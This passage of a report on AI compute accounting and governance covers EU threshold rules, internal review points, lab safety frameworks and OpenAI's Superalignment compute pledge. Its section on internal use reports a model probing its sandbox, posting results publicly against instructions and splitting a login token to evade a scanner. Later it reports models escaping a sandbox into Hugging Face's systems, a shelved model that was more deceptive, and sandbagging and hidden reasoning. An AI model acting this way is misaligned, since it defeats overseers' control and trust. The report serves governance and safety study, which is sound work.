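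| Work | European Commission | *Practical Principles* |
|---|---|---|
| Failed experiments | Leave out if only people learned from them | Count abandoned branches, and explain borderline research |
| Private synthetic data | Count, including discarded samples | Count |
| Training a teacher model | Leave out | Count, unless the teacher was already openly available |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | Leave out | Count |
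| Tests | Leave out if purely diagnostic | Leave out if done only to reduce risks to society |
| Training of earlier weights that the model reuses | Count | Count, unless the weights were already openly available |

Compute from a failed run sometimes counts toward a model's total. If a run crashes at 60 percent and resumes from a saved copy, the completed part counts because the final model was built on it. An abandoned run can also return to the total if engineers later use its weights to start a new model. The company should therefore keep the figures for failed runs, even when the current rules exclude them. Casper and colleagues want to count abandoned branches because excluding them lets developers leave out substantial parts of their work.

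Generating synthetic data can account for most of a model's compute. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the Commission counts the compute used to generate all 100. Generating a token takes roughly 2 operations per parameter, so a model with 400 billion parameters uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP to generate 10 trillion tokens. If the developer keeps a tenth of them and trains a model with 70 billion parameters on that trillion, the training takes only 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP, about 5 percent of the combined total. The other 95 percent would probably appear in the run log as inference, so someone who searched only for training jobs would miss it.

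Erben and colleagues recommended leaving out synthetic data that other models could reuse, partly because it is hard to tell from a dataset which model wrote it. The Commission accepted a version of this argument, but only for publicly available data. A developer could exploit that exception by publishing its data before training on it. For a similar problem, *Practical Principles* suggests counting open resources that the developer itself released shortly before the project began, for example in the preceding six months.

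The small model in this example is also a case of distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Under the Commission's guidelines, the student's total includes the 8 × 10^24 FLOP used to generate the data but not the 4.8 × 10^25 used to train the teacher. The total is 8.4 × 10^24, below the threshold, even if the student can do much of what the teacher can. Casper and colleagues call this the distillation loophole. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with a widely quoted budget of $6 million. It learned partly from another DeepSeek model, R1, and the budget left out the compute used to train R1.

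Casper and colleagues say the European Commission counts a teacher model's compute toward its student's total, but they were describing a draft, and the final guidelines leave it out. There is a reasonable case for leaving it out, because a company might use one large teacher for fifty small students, and counting the teacher each time would put even the weakest student over the threshold. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, according to its *General FAQ*. The simplest solution for a company is to name the teacher in the student's register entry, so that reviewers don't mistake a low compute total for a weak model.

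If engineers merge two specialised versions of the same base model, Erben and colleagues would count the base once and add the specialised training of both. For two of the products above, that gives 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP. For a mixture-of-experts model built from ten existing models, they would normally count only the largest. If each of the ten had taken 10^25 FLOP, the total would be 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's rule on reused weights appears to require adding all ten, which gives 10^26 FLOP. A company that plans to build a model this way should get legal advice before it starts.

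### Close to the threshold

A provider has to notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest, once its model passes 10^25 FLOP or it learns that the model will. The 69-day run described above would pass the threshold on its fifteenth day, but the provider couldn't wait until then to start the notification, because it would already have known from its plan that the model needed 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues think developers typically know that a model will pass the threshold one to three weeks before the final pre-training begins.

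The Commission's 30 percent margin matters for models just below the threshold, because an estimate of 7.7 × 10^24 could correspond to a true figure of 10^25. Alder 3, at 9.94 × 10^24, is well inside the margin, so its estimate is not precise enough to show that it falls below the threshold. It would be sensible to bring in lawyers when an estimate reaches about 7.7 × 10^24 instead of waiting for it to reach 10^25.

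*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) explains that these duties under the Act may cover models that a company never releases to the public. The European Commission regards a model as placed on the EU market if the company uses it in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others. An unrecorded run could therefore put a company in breach without its lawyers knowing that the model exists. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

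The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, which are not legally binding and may change. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final versions, shows that the guide level for a general-purpose model rose from 10^22 FLOP in the draft to 10^23 in the final. A company should therefore store each total along with the chips, hours, utilisation, parameters and tokens behind it. It can then recalculate under new rules without reconstructing an old run.

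### Different chips, clouds and companies

Few developers have 100,000 identical chips. For a run on several types, the European Commission suggests using an average peak speed, weighted by the number of chips of each type. If a run uses 12,000 chips at 10^15 FLOP per second and 8,000 at half that speed, the average is 8 × 10^14. This works well if all chips run for the whole time at similar utilisation. If the faster chips reach 40 percent and the slower ones 25 percent, the average utilisation per chip is 34 percent, and using it with the average speed gives a total about 6 percent too low. Calculating each type separately and adding the results avoids this error and takes hardly any more work.

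The company should also reconcile each type of chip and each cluster separately. Otherwise, an error in one place can cancel out a gap in another. If the log includes a 5-million-hour job twice on the old chips and omits one of the same size on the new chips, the overall total will still be correct.

Splitting work between cloud providers can hide the size of a project from each of them. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP at one provider for the first part of pre-training, 7 × 10^24 at a second for the rest, and 5 × 10^24 at a third for post-training. The model's total is 2 × 10^25 FLOP, but each provider has seen less than 10^25. To add the three parts reliably, the developer needs the same project number in all three accounts.

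Subsidiaries and partners create the same problem on a larger scale. *Practical Principles* treats companies in a formal partnership as one developer, so that they can't stay below a threshold by dividing the work. To apply this, the finance department can list every payment that any company in the group makes to a compute supplier, which may reveal cloud accounts that the research managers didn't know about. If a partner supplies its own chips, no payment will appear, so the partnership agreement should require the partner to report the chip type, hours and utilisation for each project.

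Sometimes a developer buys answers from another company's model and never learns which chips produced them. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* then allows an estimate based on the market price of compute. If compute costs the supplier $2 per chip-hour, a $1 million purchase covers at most 500,000 chip-hours, unless the supplier sells at a loss. At 40 percent utilisation, that is at most 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The true figure is probably much lower because the price also covers the supplier's other costs and profit, but an upper limit may be enough to show that the purchase can't affect the result.

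### Sorting chip-hours by use

A company can account for every chip-hour without knowing what the hours were for. Chan and colleagues point out that sorting compute by purpose is harder than tracking the total. Anthropic's estimate of how much research compute its AI systems used in one week of July 2026 suggests that at least one developer can produce fairly detailed figures.

Chan and colleagues propose that companies measure how their compute is distributed across seven uses: pre-training, mid-training, post-training, evaluation, experiments, internal inference and serving customers. They want to know how far AI systems have taken over AI research, and a growing share for internal inference could be a sign that these systems are doing more of it. Comparing internal inference with customer use helps rule out ordinary growth. If internal inference doubles from 5 million to 10 million chip-hours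 while customer use doubles from 30 million to 60 million, the company may simply have become larger. If customer use stays at 30 million, staff are probably relying on AI systems more.

The invented developer couldn't calculate this measure from its quarterly accounts, which have no row for internal inference. Its staff's use of models is probably recorded under either "experiments" or "serving customers", depending on which machines processed the requests. Evaluation has no row either, so the company could balance its accounts and still not know whether it used 2 million or 12 million chip-hours on testing.

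Chan and colleagues suggest sorting the hours with software that tags each job on the cluster and a separate program that classifies the logs of chats and AI agents. Researchers would not have to label thousands of jobs themselves, but the software would make mistakes. If it miscategorized 5 percent of the 90 million experimental chip-hours, the error would be 4.5 million chip-hours, about two thirds of what a threshold-sized run needs. Companies may also define the categories differently, so their post-training shares may not be comparable.

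A company can reduce the errors by also asking researchers for a label and having a person review large jobs where the researcher's label and the software's disagree. Some checks don't require the software to interpret the research. For example, an evaluation normally reads a model's weights and saves scores. If a job labelled as an evaluation saves new weights, somebody has probably trained a model, and the checker should ask for the model's register entry.

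## Reviews before training, internal use and outside tests

A check of the accounts can find a model only after someone has trained it. A review point comes earlier, and nobody may continue past it until a named person or body has approved the next step. A large developer needs about six review points, from the first request for chips to a public release. The table shows one workable arrangement, which keeps the small allowance of chip-hours for each new project.

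| Review point | Trigger | Papers | Who decides | Who can object | What the register keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding a project | A request for more than 2,000 chip-hours | Half a page on the purpose, parent model, data and abilities the work may improve | Budget holder | Teams that would lose chips, safety reviewers | Amount, end date, conditions |
| Starting a large run | More than 100,000 chip-hours, or a sensitive purpose | Compute estimate, expected abilities, security plan, reasons to stop | Heads of research and safety, jointly | Security and legal staff | The plan and every later change |
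| First internal use | Someone outside the training team wants to run the model | First test results, list of users, tools and networks | Head of safety | Security staff, the model's owner | Exact version, users, expiry date |
| Wider internal access | More users, new tools or longer unattended work | Full test results, incidents so far | Head of safety and a senior executive | Anyone who has used the model | New limits and the reasons for them |
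| Testing with outsiders | Anyone outside the company will run the model | Written terms on version, purpose, users and reporting | Head of safety, after legal advice | Security staff, the testers | Who received what, and what they found |
| Release | Customers or the public will get the model, or a major change to it | All test results, safeguards, open objections | Chief executive | Safety advisers, the board | Decision, reasons, dissent |

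An objection should hold up the work until the person deciding has answered it in writing, and both should stay in the register. Objectors shouldn't have a veto, because one cautious colleague could then stop the whole company.

### Before training

The funding review is the easiest stage at which to ask what a project is for. When Brandt asks for 25,000 chip-hours to retrain Alder 3, the manager can approve the request in minutes. But Brandt writes that the training should make the model better at finding security flaws, so a copy of the request goes to a safety reviewer. The reviewer can't judge a model that doesn't exist yet, and has little reason to refuse the request, but could sensibly require that only Brandt and two testers use the retrained model, Alder 3-S, until they have tested it.

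A large run needs a fuller review because stopping it later is expensive. If a review delays a run on 20,000 chips for two weeks and nobody else can use the chips, the company wastes 6.7 million chip-hours, or about $13 million. Reviewers have time to finish before the reservation starts because the run takes months to plan. The plan should list the results that would make the company stop, because people will agree on those more easily before they have spent the money.

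One approval at the start may not be enough for reinforcement learning, because a model that learns by trial and error from rewards can develop unwanted behaviour during the run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should need structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company's long-term aim is a safety case, a comprehensive argument from evidence about a system's risks, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI concedes that this rigour is hard to achieve for AI because each new level of capability adds its own complexity. A modest version would be a short written review after each quarter of the planned compute, or about every 17 days in a 69-day run.

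### Inside the company

Colleagues who try out a new model give it real tasks, files and tools, and it may behave in ways that the tests didn't reveal. OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that this happened with a model it had designed to work alone for very long periods. During one internal evaluation, staff told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions called for submission to a public website. The model spent an hour looking for a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then posted the results publicly. In another case, a scanner blocked it from using a login token, so it split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them later.

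OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. It then replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It restored limited access only after this replay.

This account comes from OpenAI itself and doesn't give the number of sessions or incidents. But OpenAI had little to gain from inventing failures, so the account is fairly good evidence that tests before first use can miss serious behaviour. It also shows that limiting the number of users is not enough, since the model reached a public website while OpenAI was still restricting its use. The first approval for internal use should therefore list the tools and networks the model can reach, as well as the people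 who can use it.

Wider access should depend on what happened during the limited trial, but a trial can easily be too short to be informative. If a model does something dangerous in one session out of 200, the chance of seeing it at least once in 50 sessions is 1 − 0.995^50, or about 22 percent. In 500 sessions, the chance is about 92 percent. The approval should therefore set the trial's length in sessions, not weeks, because a two-week trial with three busy users may produce hardly any evidence.

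### Outside testers and release

Written terms with outside testers could prevent disputes like the one between OpenAI and Microsoft over the test in India, and they should also cover security. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promises to give outside testers recommended security controls for riskier work. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's safety framework, also reviews major contracts such as deployment partnerships.

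Developers can also have outside testers work on site. OpenAI began hosting assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in November 2026, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its protocols for them cover a secure on-site environment, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Testers who work on site don't need a copy of the model's files, so the developer has fewer copies to track.

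By the time a model is released, it should be extensively documented. OpenAI uses two main documents, a Capabilities Report on what the model can do and a Safeguards Report on how the company will prevent harm. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, staff also record why the remaining risk is acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. Recording this would be useful at every review point. For Alder 3-S, the approval might state that it covers three users and no internet access, and that it lapses if anyone adds tools.

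Reviewers also need a rule for unclear results. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it concluded that the model had not reached the company's threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. To avoid relying on that judgment alone, it had already committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule this out. Both rules put the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead, so an inconclusive test doesn't count as a pass.

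### What a compute trigger misses

Every plan for a large run includes a compute estimate, so compute is a good trigger for reviewing plans. It works poorly for finished models because their abilities also depend on their data, parent model, tools and how long they can work on a problem.

A limit of 100,000 chip-hours, or of 10^25 FLOP, would miss Alder 3-S and could miss a distilled model. The problem may be growing, since OpenAI revised its safety framework in 2025 partly because advances in reasoning could produce new abilities with less training than before.

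Anthropic's early experience shows how hard it is to predict a model's abilities from its scale. Its first policy called for tests with a safety margin wide enough to cover a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024, the company reported that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish that margin. It had relied on observation and rough predictions because it couldn't predict the margin confidently with its techniques.

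OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main safety framework, bases its triggers on capability. It applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a dangerous level of ability not covered by an existing Safeguards Report, including distilled models that turn out unexpectedly strong. However, if the original model was below the "High" threshold, a fine-tuned copy ordinarily needs no extra measures unless someone has reason to believe that its abilities have increased significantly. For Alder 3-S, Brandt's short security test provided the only such reason.

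The remedy is to run a short automatic test on every new model. If a developer registers 1,000 models in a quarter and each test takes 200 chip-hours, the tests use 200,000 chip-hours, less than 0.1 percent of what the invented company's 100,000 chips provide in that time. A large run, a sensitive purpose, a dangerous parent model or a high score on the short test should each trigger a full review. A model could still pass the test by deliberately performing badly, which researchers call sandbagging, so a sensitive purpose or a dangerous parent model should trigger the review even when the score is low.

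### Three safety frameworks

Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies both cover some models that only their own staff use. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must cover any internal model that could pose much greater risks than earlier models in automated research or "high-stakes misalignment" (an AI system with access to sensitive assets acting against its developers' intentions). At a minimum, this includes any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

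If such a model appears between reports, Anthropic has 30 days after recognising the risk to publish an analysis. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant deployment decisions, but staff can start using the model before the company publishes its analysis. The next Risk Report has to explain how the company made the decision and whether it still looks reasonable. A specialised model such as Alder 3-S could fall outside these rules, because the report doesn't have to cover an internal model solely for its skill at finding security flaws.

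OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers significant agents that only its staff use, if they substantially extend what AI systems can do. Models at the "Critical" level, the higher of its two thresholds, need safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release the models. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers internal use only "in some cases", and only for the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

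At both companies, the chief executive has the main say. Anthropic's chief executive decides together with the Responsible Scaling Officer, and they then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body that elects most of the directors. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and the trust must both approve.

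At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the reports and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a designee decides. The company's leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms and can act without its participation, though the board can reverse a decision. This arrangement makes it clear who is responsible, but the person deciding is also responsible for revenue, and the advisers owe their positions to the people they advise.

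Advisers also depend on staff to prepare the evidence. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI says the team still exists.

Anthropic is more open about exceptions than OpenAI. It promises to track noteworthy departures from the safeguards it has described and to report them, generally in the next Risk Report, so an exception can take up to six months to become public. It has also published a list of its own lapses, which included finishing one round of tests three days late and leaving some basic techniques out of others in the policy's first year. OpenAI documents the advisory group's decisions and reasoning, lets employees request a summary, and promises to investigate possible breaches. But its *Preparedness Framework* contains no general promise to publish them, so an exception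 may never become public.

Google DeepMind's safety reviews had focused on public launches. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework extended them to large-scale internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. The framework leaves approval to the appropriate governance body within the company and doesn't name an individual officer. The closest it comes to reporting exceptions is an aim to inform governments when a model poses a serious risk that the company has not controlled, a much higher threshold than a departure from the rules.

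Reviewers have more power if the company has committed to acting on what they find. Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the February 2026 rewrite. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. It argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace. The company can still pause, but a reviewer who wants it to will usually have to persuade it without a rule that requires a pause.

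### Models that stay inside

Stix and colleagues argued in April 2025 that AI companies will use their most capable models internally before anyone else can use them. They reasoned that skilled AI researchers are a developer's scarcest resource, and that a model able to do some of their work helps the company build a better model, which can do still more. A leading company could then gain more from using its best model than from selling it, and would avoid showing competitors what it has. Since companies and governments have mostly focused on models that reach the public, the strongest models could receive the least scrutiny.

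They compare this with work on dangerous biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides, where rules on risk assessment and access can apply well before anything reaches the market. Their recommendations are:

- test models for hidden aims before internal use, and extend safety frameworks to cover that use
- set tiers of access according to what each person needs
- create a board that decides on internal deployment and a separate team that monitors it
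- write a description of each system and its tests before internal use, and share it with selected staff and government agencies
- prepare emergency plans with governments

Dividing the work between a board and a team is probably the most useful of these for a reviewer. People who have approved a model may be slow to see that they were wrong, and a separate team has less reason to defend the decision. The economic part of the argument is less certain, because a company that spends as much on chips as Anthropic does needs revenue from customers and so has a strong reason to keep releasing models.

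Internal deployment now has some governance, which Stix and colleagues had described as apparently absent. The companies' frameworks partly cover it, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, treats it as a separate stage between research and release, with alignment tests and close monitoring.

That month, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their most capable internal models, according to the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026). Some want to keep future models for internal use only, and others want to stop training new ones. Their worries include models that cheat to earn rewards in training and models that hide their reasoning or give a cover story to the people monitoring them. Axios spoke to more than two dozen people, which is a substantial number of sources but too few to show how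 common the view is among thousands of employees. Both companies also had new models on sale that month.

If a developer keeps a model internal, the release review never takes place, and the approval for internal use is the only one the model gets. As an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios, keeping a model internal doesn't in itself make it safe. The developer should still run the full set of release tests and let the approval expire after, say, three months. Otherwise, a model that was too dangerous to sell could stay in daily use based only on a trial with a handful of colleagues.

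### What stopping cost OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing some of its models for offensive cyber skills when they escaped their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. OpenAI immediately paused research cluster workloads in which frontier models could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then examined each workload before letting it resume.

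On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out "Critical" cyber abilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and said it would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra did meet the "Critical" threshold, the first of its models to do so, according to *Path to Astra*.

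OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. As of 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company also introduced a monitoring system in which simple detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token and more powerful AI systems investigate anything suspicious. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, on-call staff have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work.

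The monitoring adds about 20 percent to the inference compute that it covers, which is much less than 20 percent of all the company's compute. If the invented developer monitored 30 million chip-hours of inference in a quarter, it would use an extra 6 million chip-hours, which would cost $12 million. That is 2.8 percent of its total and nearly enough to train a model at the EU threshold. OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the monitoring, and Anthropic said that it, for its part, saw no need to slow down, according to Constantin's *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (2026).

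The episode shows that a leading developer will delay valuable work when it is worried enough. It is weaker evidence that scheduled reviews work, because the first pause followed a break-in at another company. Until then, OpenAI had not monitored every training run and test in which models used tools. The second pause did follow from an internal test and a written threshold. The framework's guidance is to halt further development of a Critical model until the company has specified adequate safeguards, but OpenAI allowed work that met its new requirements to continue. It may have regarded those requirements as the missing safeguards, but outsiders cannot check how strictly it applied them.

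In September, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks that users had authorised.

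This is better evidence for review points, because OpenAI had a finished model and a planned release date and gave up both because of test results. The loss may have been moderate, since a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was on sale by late November. A decision against release also does not settle whether staff may use the model. A model that strays from its authorised tasks could do as much damage inside the company as outside it, because it may have access to code and research clusters. A failed release review should therefore automatically reopen the approval for internal use.

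### Keeping reviews quick and useful

Researchers have good reason to worry that reviews will slow them down and then become a formality. Giving all 1,000 new models in a quarter an 80-hour review would require about 167 full-time reviewers, most of whom would spend their time on harmless experiments. Reviewers with that much work start approving whatever looks familiar.

Sorting models into review tiers solves most of this problem. Suppose 900 of the models pass the automatic test and need no human approval for the team's own use, 90 go to one reviewer for four hours each, and 10 get the full 80 hours. The total is 1,160 hours a quarter, or enough work for two or three people. Teams may describe their work so that it lands in the lowest tier. To discourage this, reviewers could check a random 2 percent of the models that passed automatically, or 18 a quarter, and move a team's next few projects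 up a tier if its descriptions are misleading.

Each tier also needs a time limit, perhaps two working days for a single reviewer and ten for a full review. The exact limit matters less than what happens when it expires. If the model is low-risk, a few named users can be allowed to use it without a response from the reviewer. If it is high-risk, the work should stay paused and the decision should move to a senior executive, so that a dangerous model isn't approved by default because a reviewer is overloaded. Limits can also be too tight. Anthropic missed its three-month testing interval by three days and then extended the interval to six months, partly to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests.

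The company can check whether the reviews are more than a formality by counting how often they lead to a change, such as a refusal, a delay, an extra test or a shorter list of users. Corrections to the wording of a form shouldn't count, or reviewers could raise the count by being fussy. If full reviews change one decision in 20, the chance that 60 in a row change nothing is 0.95^60, or about 5 percent. A run like that suggests the reviewers have stopped checking carefully or the teams have learned to fix problems before they apply. The company can tell which by asking teams to list what they changed while preparing their papers. If the lists are empty too, it should replace the reviewers or drop the review.

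## Checking how much goes to safety work

Reviewers can judge a model only if someone has built the tests and studied how such models go wrong, and that work also needs compute. Some developers promise to reserve a share of their compute for it, and others publish the share they used. OpenAI made the best-known promise, but its exact terms are still unclear.

### OpenAI's Superalignment pledge

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a team to work on superintelligence alignment, the problem of getting AI systems much smarter than people to do what people intend. The Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years. In the announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company pledged that "over the next four years" it would devote to this problem 20 percent of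 the compute it had "secured to date".

In May 2024 the team's two leaders left, and OpenAI disbanded the team, which then had about 25 members. Kahn (2024) reported in the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received the promised compute. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said it got far less, through the regular budget that OpenAI reassesses every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between budget meetings, but OpenAI's leaders routinely turned this team down. The same people said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and that Mira Murati was among those who made the decisions. Neither replied to Kahn's questions.

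Leike had already complained publicly that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute". Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive and then lost influence. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. If so, the boardroom fight did not start it, and the team had probably never had chips that managers couldn't reassign.

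OpenAI did not comment on the report. Altman and Greg Brockman had answered Leike's posts by thanking him and saying that safety work had to keep pace with each new model. They also described an approach that relied more on testing models in development and less on theories about future ones. Kahn's account of their reply includes nothing about the 20 percent.

The sources were anonymous, and some may have resented how the company treated the team. But there were six of them, and Leike made a similar complaint under his own name, so there is good evidence that the team received much less than it expected. Sutskever and Brockman later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). But, as with the GPT-4 Turbo dispute, the verdict doesn't settle whether the company kept its promise.

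The cluster's log alone can't show whether a team is short of compute, because it lists only the jobs that ran, not the requests that were refused. To find out, a company also has to record every request, with the date, the amount, the answer and the name of whoever gave it.

### What 20 percent could mean

One of Kahn's sources said that nobody gave the team a clear metric for calculating the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent at first, with most of the compute coming in the fourth year.

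The choice matters a lot because developers' compute grows so fast. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute in the first year and the total triples every year, to 300, 900 and then 2,700 units. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's compute spending is growing at about this rate.

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Units in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 80 |
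| 20 units in total, spread evenly | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 20 |
| 20 units in total, 17 of them in the last year | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 20 |
| 20 percent of each year's total | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 800 |

The most generous reading gives safety research 40 times as much compute as the least generous. OpenAI's words "to date" seem to rule out the most generous reading, but people could easily drop them when restating the pledge. The South China Morning Post wrote that OpenAI was dedicating 20 percent of the compute "it has secured over the next four years", which sounds as if future purchases count. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes Leike's tweet that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

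The first two readings differ because "compute" can mean either chips or chip-hours. A company with 10,000 chips might set aside 2,000 of them for four years, which gives its safety researchers about 70 million chip-hours. Or it might set aside 20 percent of one year's chip-hours, about 17.5 million, for them to use over four years, which is equivalent to 500 chips for that period. "Secured" is also vague, because it could cover chips a supplier had promised but not yet delivered.

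OpenAI also made its pledge to the problem of superintelligence alignment rather than to a particular team. In the announcement, it called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but said it expected many other teams to contribute. OpenAI could therefore have counted those teams' alignment work toward the pledge, but not its work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT, which the announcement described as additional.

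This limits what Kahn's report can prove. The sources agreed that the team never had close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. That is strong evidence against the first reading, at least if the compute was meant for the team. They gave no figure, so it is uncertain whether the team got the 5 percent that the second reading would require in the first year. Under the third reading, OpenAI could say that most of the compute isn't due until the fourth year, which ends in July 2027. The wording allows that defence, though nobody seems to have offered it, and it would be a poor one for a company that had disbanded the team.

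### Writing a pledge that someone can check

To check a pledge to devote a percentage of resources to safety work, a person needs to know the total that the percentage is based on, the period it covers, and the unit of measurement. The pledge also has to name someone who decides which work counts as safety work and someone who reports the result.

| Term | OpenAI's wording in 2023 | A version that someone can check |
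|---|---|---|
| Base | Compute "secured to date" | All chip-hours used for research |
| Period | "The next four years" | Each calendar quarter |
| Unit | Not stated | Chip-hours, listed by type of chip |
| Who classifies the work | Not stated | The head of safety, using published rules |
| Who reports | Not stated | The head of finance, within 30 days of the quarter's end |

The developer in the earlier example used 123 million chip-hours for research in one quarter, counting both experiments and the final training run. A 20 percent pledge on the terms in the last column would come to 24.6 million chip-hours. If safety projects received only 8 million, the head of finance would have to report the shortfall of 16.6 million within a month. At that point, the people affected would still be in their jobs and the next quarter's budget could make up the difference.

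Listing the type of chip prevents a less obvious shortfall. Suppose safety researchers get 20 percent of the chip-hours, but on old chips that are half as fast as everyone else's. At equal utilisation, they do 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 units of work while the others do 0.8, so they perform only about 11 percent of all operations.

A pledge should also cover chips that a team is offered but doesn't use. It would be unfair to blame managers for chips that researchers leave idle, but researchers may be unable to make good use of chips that arrive at two days' notice or that other jobs can interrupt at any time. The simplest rule is to report both what the company offered and what the researchers used, and to count an offer only if it came with reasonable notice.

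### Anthropic's figures for one week in July

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate of the compute it had used, which avoids some of the problems of a promise. Days earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. According to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026), the company measures how it allocates compute partly because compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Measuring it could therefore help enforce a slowdown.

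Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research AI itself performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and where its compute goes. Among the press reports, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives the most detailed account of the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

For the first measurement, Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents dated July 2026, and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Its own model, Claude, then studied how staff and AI systems did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the AI's role on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. By August, Claude was leading about 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February, but it did none of the measured work entirely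 alone. Because both models were Claude, they may have shared some errors.

Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its agents in August. A monitor that checks actions before they happen had blocked about one in 47,000.

From 13 to 20 July, about 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety research. The company considers this a cautious estimate because it did not count work that improves both capability and safety, or the compute that runs its safety classifiers (programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs for misuse).

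Press accounts disagree about what the second compute figure, 12 percent, measures. EconoTimes reports that AI-led research used 12 percent of all research compute, while 凤凰网 reports that safety work received 12 percent of the compute used for AI-led research. If 凤凰网 is right, safety's share of compute is twice as large in AI-led research as in research overall, but the share of research compute that went to AI-led work is unknown. 凤凰网's account is fuller and may well be right, but anyone comparing Anthropic's 12 percent with another company's figure should first establish what it is a percentage of.

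Neither version can be compared directly with the 26 percent of work that Claude was leading, because that figure comes from classifying tasks, and a task that takes an agent a few minutes may use hardly any compute.

Safety research's 6 percent share of research compute is a smaller share of all compute. Serving customers took less than a third of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. If research took the other two thirds, safety research had about 4 percent of the total.

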